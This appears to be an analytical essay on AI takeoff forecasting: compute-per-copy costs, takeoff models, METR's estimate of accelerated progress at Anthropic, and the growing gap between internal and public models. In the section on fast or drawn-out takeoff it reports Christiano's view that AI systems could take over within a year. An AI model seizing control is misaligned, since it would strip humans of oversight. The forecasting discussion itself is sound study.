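Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. According to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), Davidson split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute must grow to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The share of tasks automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers together determine how fast software improves, which in turn raises effective compute. Davidson also let extra run-time compute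 substitute for training compute, within limits. A newly automated task can therefore need a lot of run-time compute at first and less later, much as Ord expects.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also divides compute between training and inference. It adds adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly. After a costly release, those costs would slow growth in the number of copies.

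In later work at Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden examine whether AI could improve its own software fast enough for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. They look mainly at how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. If the compute each AI researcher needs is halved, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Progress accelerates if this larger workforce finds the next halving in less time than the last one took. This analysis holds ability fixed, so compute per copy only falls. If every smarter researcher also needed twice the compute, the workforce wouldn't grow, and any acceleration would have to come from better ideas alone.

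Some forecasts exclude expensive copies by definition. The *Takeoff Forecast* published with the 2025 scenario AI 2027 defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the best human's job "faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies". A system that cost as much as a human researcher would not qualify. The forecast therefore starts timing the takeoff only after Ord's initial period of costly human-level AI has ended.

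### Taste matters more than numbers

The forecasting group behind that scenario, the AI Futures Project, replaced it with a more detailed model in December 2025. For each coding task, the model adds human and AI labour:

**labour on a task = human coders + η × compute assigned to the task**

Here η is the number of human-equivalent coders that one unit of compute supports, so each copy needs 1 ÷ η units of compute. Once AI can do a task, η grows with effective compute, so compute per copy for that task can start high but can only fall. Harder tasks become automatable later, each with its own initial compute per copy.

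Two further assumptions make a high cost matter less than Ord's arithmetic suggests. By default, the model assumes that the combined output of coders working in parallel grows with the square root of their number, so 1% as many copies still produce 10% of the output. It then multiplies the rate of experiments by "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, which does not depend on the number of copies. In this model, a few expensive copies with excellent taste could direct all of a company's experiments.

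If the model's assumptions about taste are right, the high cost of running copies would slow the automation of coding much more than what comes after it. The later stage is also more uncertain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), under median assumptions, improving taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to software research take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the one before.

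The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. Inference scaling worsens a weakness in this method, because a horizon that lengthened when agents got bigger budgets would be counted as an improvement in the underlying model. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the compute requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one based on revenue.

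Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) cuts the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to eight. It assumes that training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate, which rules out a rise in the compute each copy needs for a given ability. It also assumes that automated tasks never hold up research, because AI does them so much faster than people do the rest. If a share f of the work is automated, research labour speeds up by 1 ÷ (1 − f), so 99% automation gives a hundredfold speed-up however many copies are running. That seems implausible if there is only enough compute to run a few copies.

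### When AI research would sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group of economists that includes Parker Whitfill, ask a narrower question. Would AI progress keep accelerating if people, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing? It would if one round of improvement produced a larger next round:

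**return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1**

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 if capability is measured as the exponential of Epoch AI's general index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

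The paper estimates that the real figure has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a model generation roughly 16 points above the one that launched with the company's coding agent, and the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16, is 0.087. This is probably too high. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic implies an uplift above 2. A twofold gain over 16 points would give about 4% per point.

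Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the middle term a second way. They treat effective AI researchers as inference compute multiplied by capability raised to a power γ, estimated from older data at 0.15 to 0.3. The middle term then equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference for AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, inference would need to take about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and if γ is 0.15, even the entire budget would fall just short. They have almost no data on the share spent on inference, but OpenAI reported in July that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of its research compute in six months.

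The formula has no separate term for compute per copy. Suppose a new model scored ten points higher only because it used 100 times as much compute on every task. The formula would give a higher number of researchers, even though the fleet would run only 1% as many copies. To use the formula, capability therefore has to be measured at a fixed compute budget, and index scores usually aren't measured that way.

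### The November forecasts

METR's study of Anthropic changed several forecasts. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's internal models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

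Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI progress was roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning one that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached that date in several ways.

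| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research gain per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

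The full model gives a later date when its runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration.

The methods agree more closely than the evidence warrants, because several share inputs. The 1.7 figure comes from one company, METR's 80% is a guess, and the public report omits the data behind its conclusion that training compute does not explain the speed-up. None of the trend lines in the table includes the cost of running a copy.

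### Fast or drawn out

Others who expect abrupt change go further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a long-standing alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months on the present course.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects that if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, takeoff could be extremely fast, because a great deal of compute will have accumulated and the first methods to reach the threshold will waste it. Ord also expects the first methods to be wasteful, but he predicts a more gradual transition. They disagree about how long the waste would last. If it lasts for years, the world gets the warning Ord expects. If AI researchers can remove most of it in weeks, a small number of copies that are expensive to run becomes a large number of cheap ones almost at once.

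Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who ran Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that human-level AI was about three decades away. The case for slower change relies mostly on bottlenecks.

Inference Magazine argues that if experiments limit research, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's isn't worth running, because its chips would be more useful for experiments. The more compute each copy uses, the better its ideas would have to be to justify running it.

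Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could stall. Suppose training relies on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Making that one 100 times more efficient cuts total compute to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency only nearly doubles. The company's progress would speed up, then slow down until AI could improve the other process too. They think AI is most likely to speed up work that is easy to check, such as code and mathematics. An acceleration could therefore be sudden inside a company and in a few technical fields, but slow across the economy. Politics may slow it further. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

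*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that if reinforcement learning or larger inference budgets had caused the jump, neither could keep growing so fast. In November 2026 METR still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, nearly the same as the post's 3.5. The slowdown may still come, but since the post appeared, better pre-training and AI's own contribution to research have also begun to drive the fast pace.

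### The gap between internal and public models

For most of 2026, the best models were available only inside the companies that built them. OpenAI announced Astra's mathematical results before releasing the model, and by the time customers were using Astra, OpenAI was training a stronger one. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from internal models.

Delaying a model's release widens this gap, and faster progress widens it more. METR estimates that the combined score of Anthropic's models rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Each month of delay therefore put the public about 1.25 points further behind at the old rate, compared with 2.4 points at the new one. At the new rate, a three-month delay adds about 7 points to the jump customers see when the model is released.

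Anthropic's pause on general release keeps new abilities from people who would misuse them and gives the company time to improve its filters. But its own researchers can keep using the models after a self-imposed 14-day wait, so work inside the company can pull ahead of work outside. If the pause ends with a cheaper and much better model, customers would get the same kind of jump as in the fourth row of the table of releases. Letting outside evaluators test the model during the pause would give some warning without giving everyone access.

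So far such warnings have come late. METR published its estimate on November 5, 2026, about 13 months after the acceleration it describes began. Public benchmarks may not give earlier warning. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can start to amplify itself before any speed-up is visible, and progress can also be fast without amplifying itself. At 29 points a year, outsiders who rely on a single annual review could be 29 points behind the best internal models, which is almost two years of progress at the old pace.
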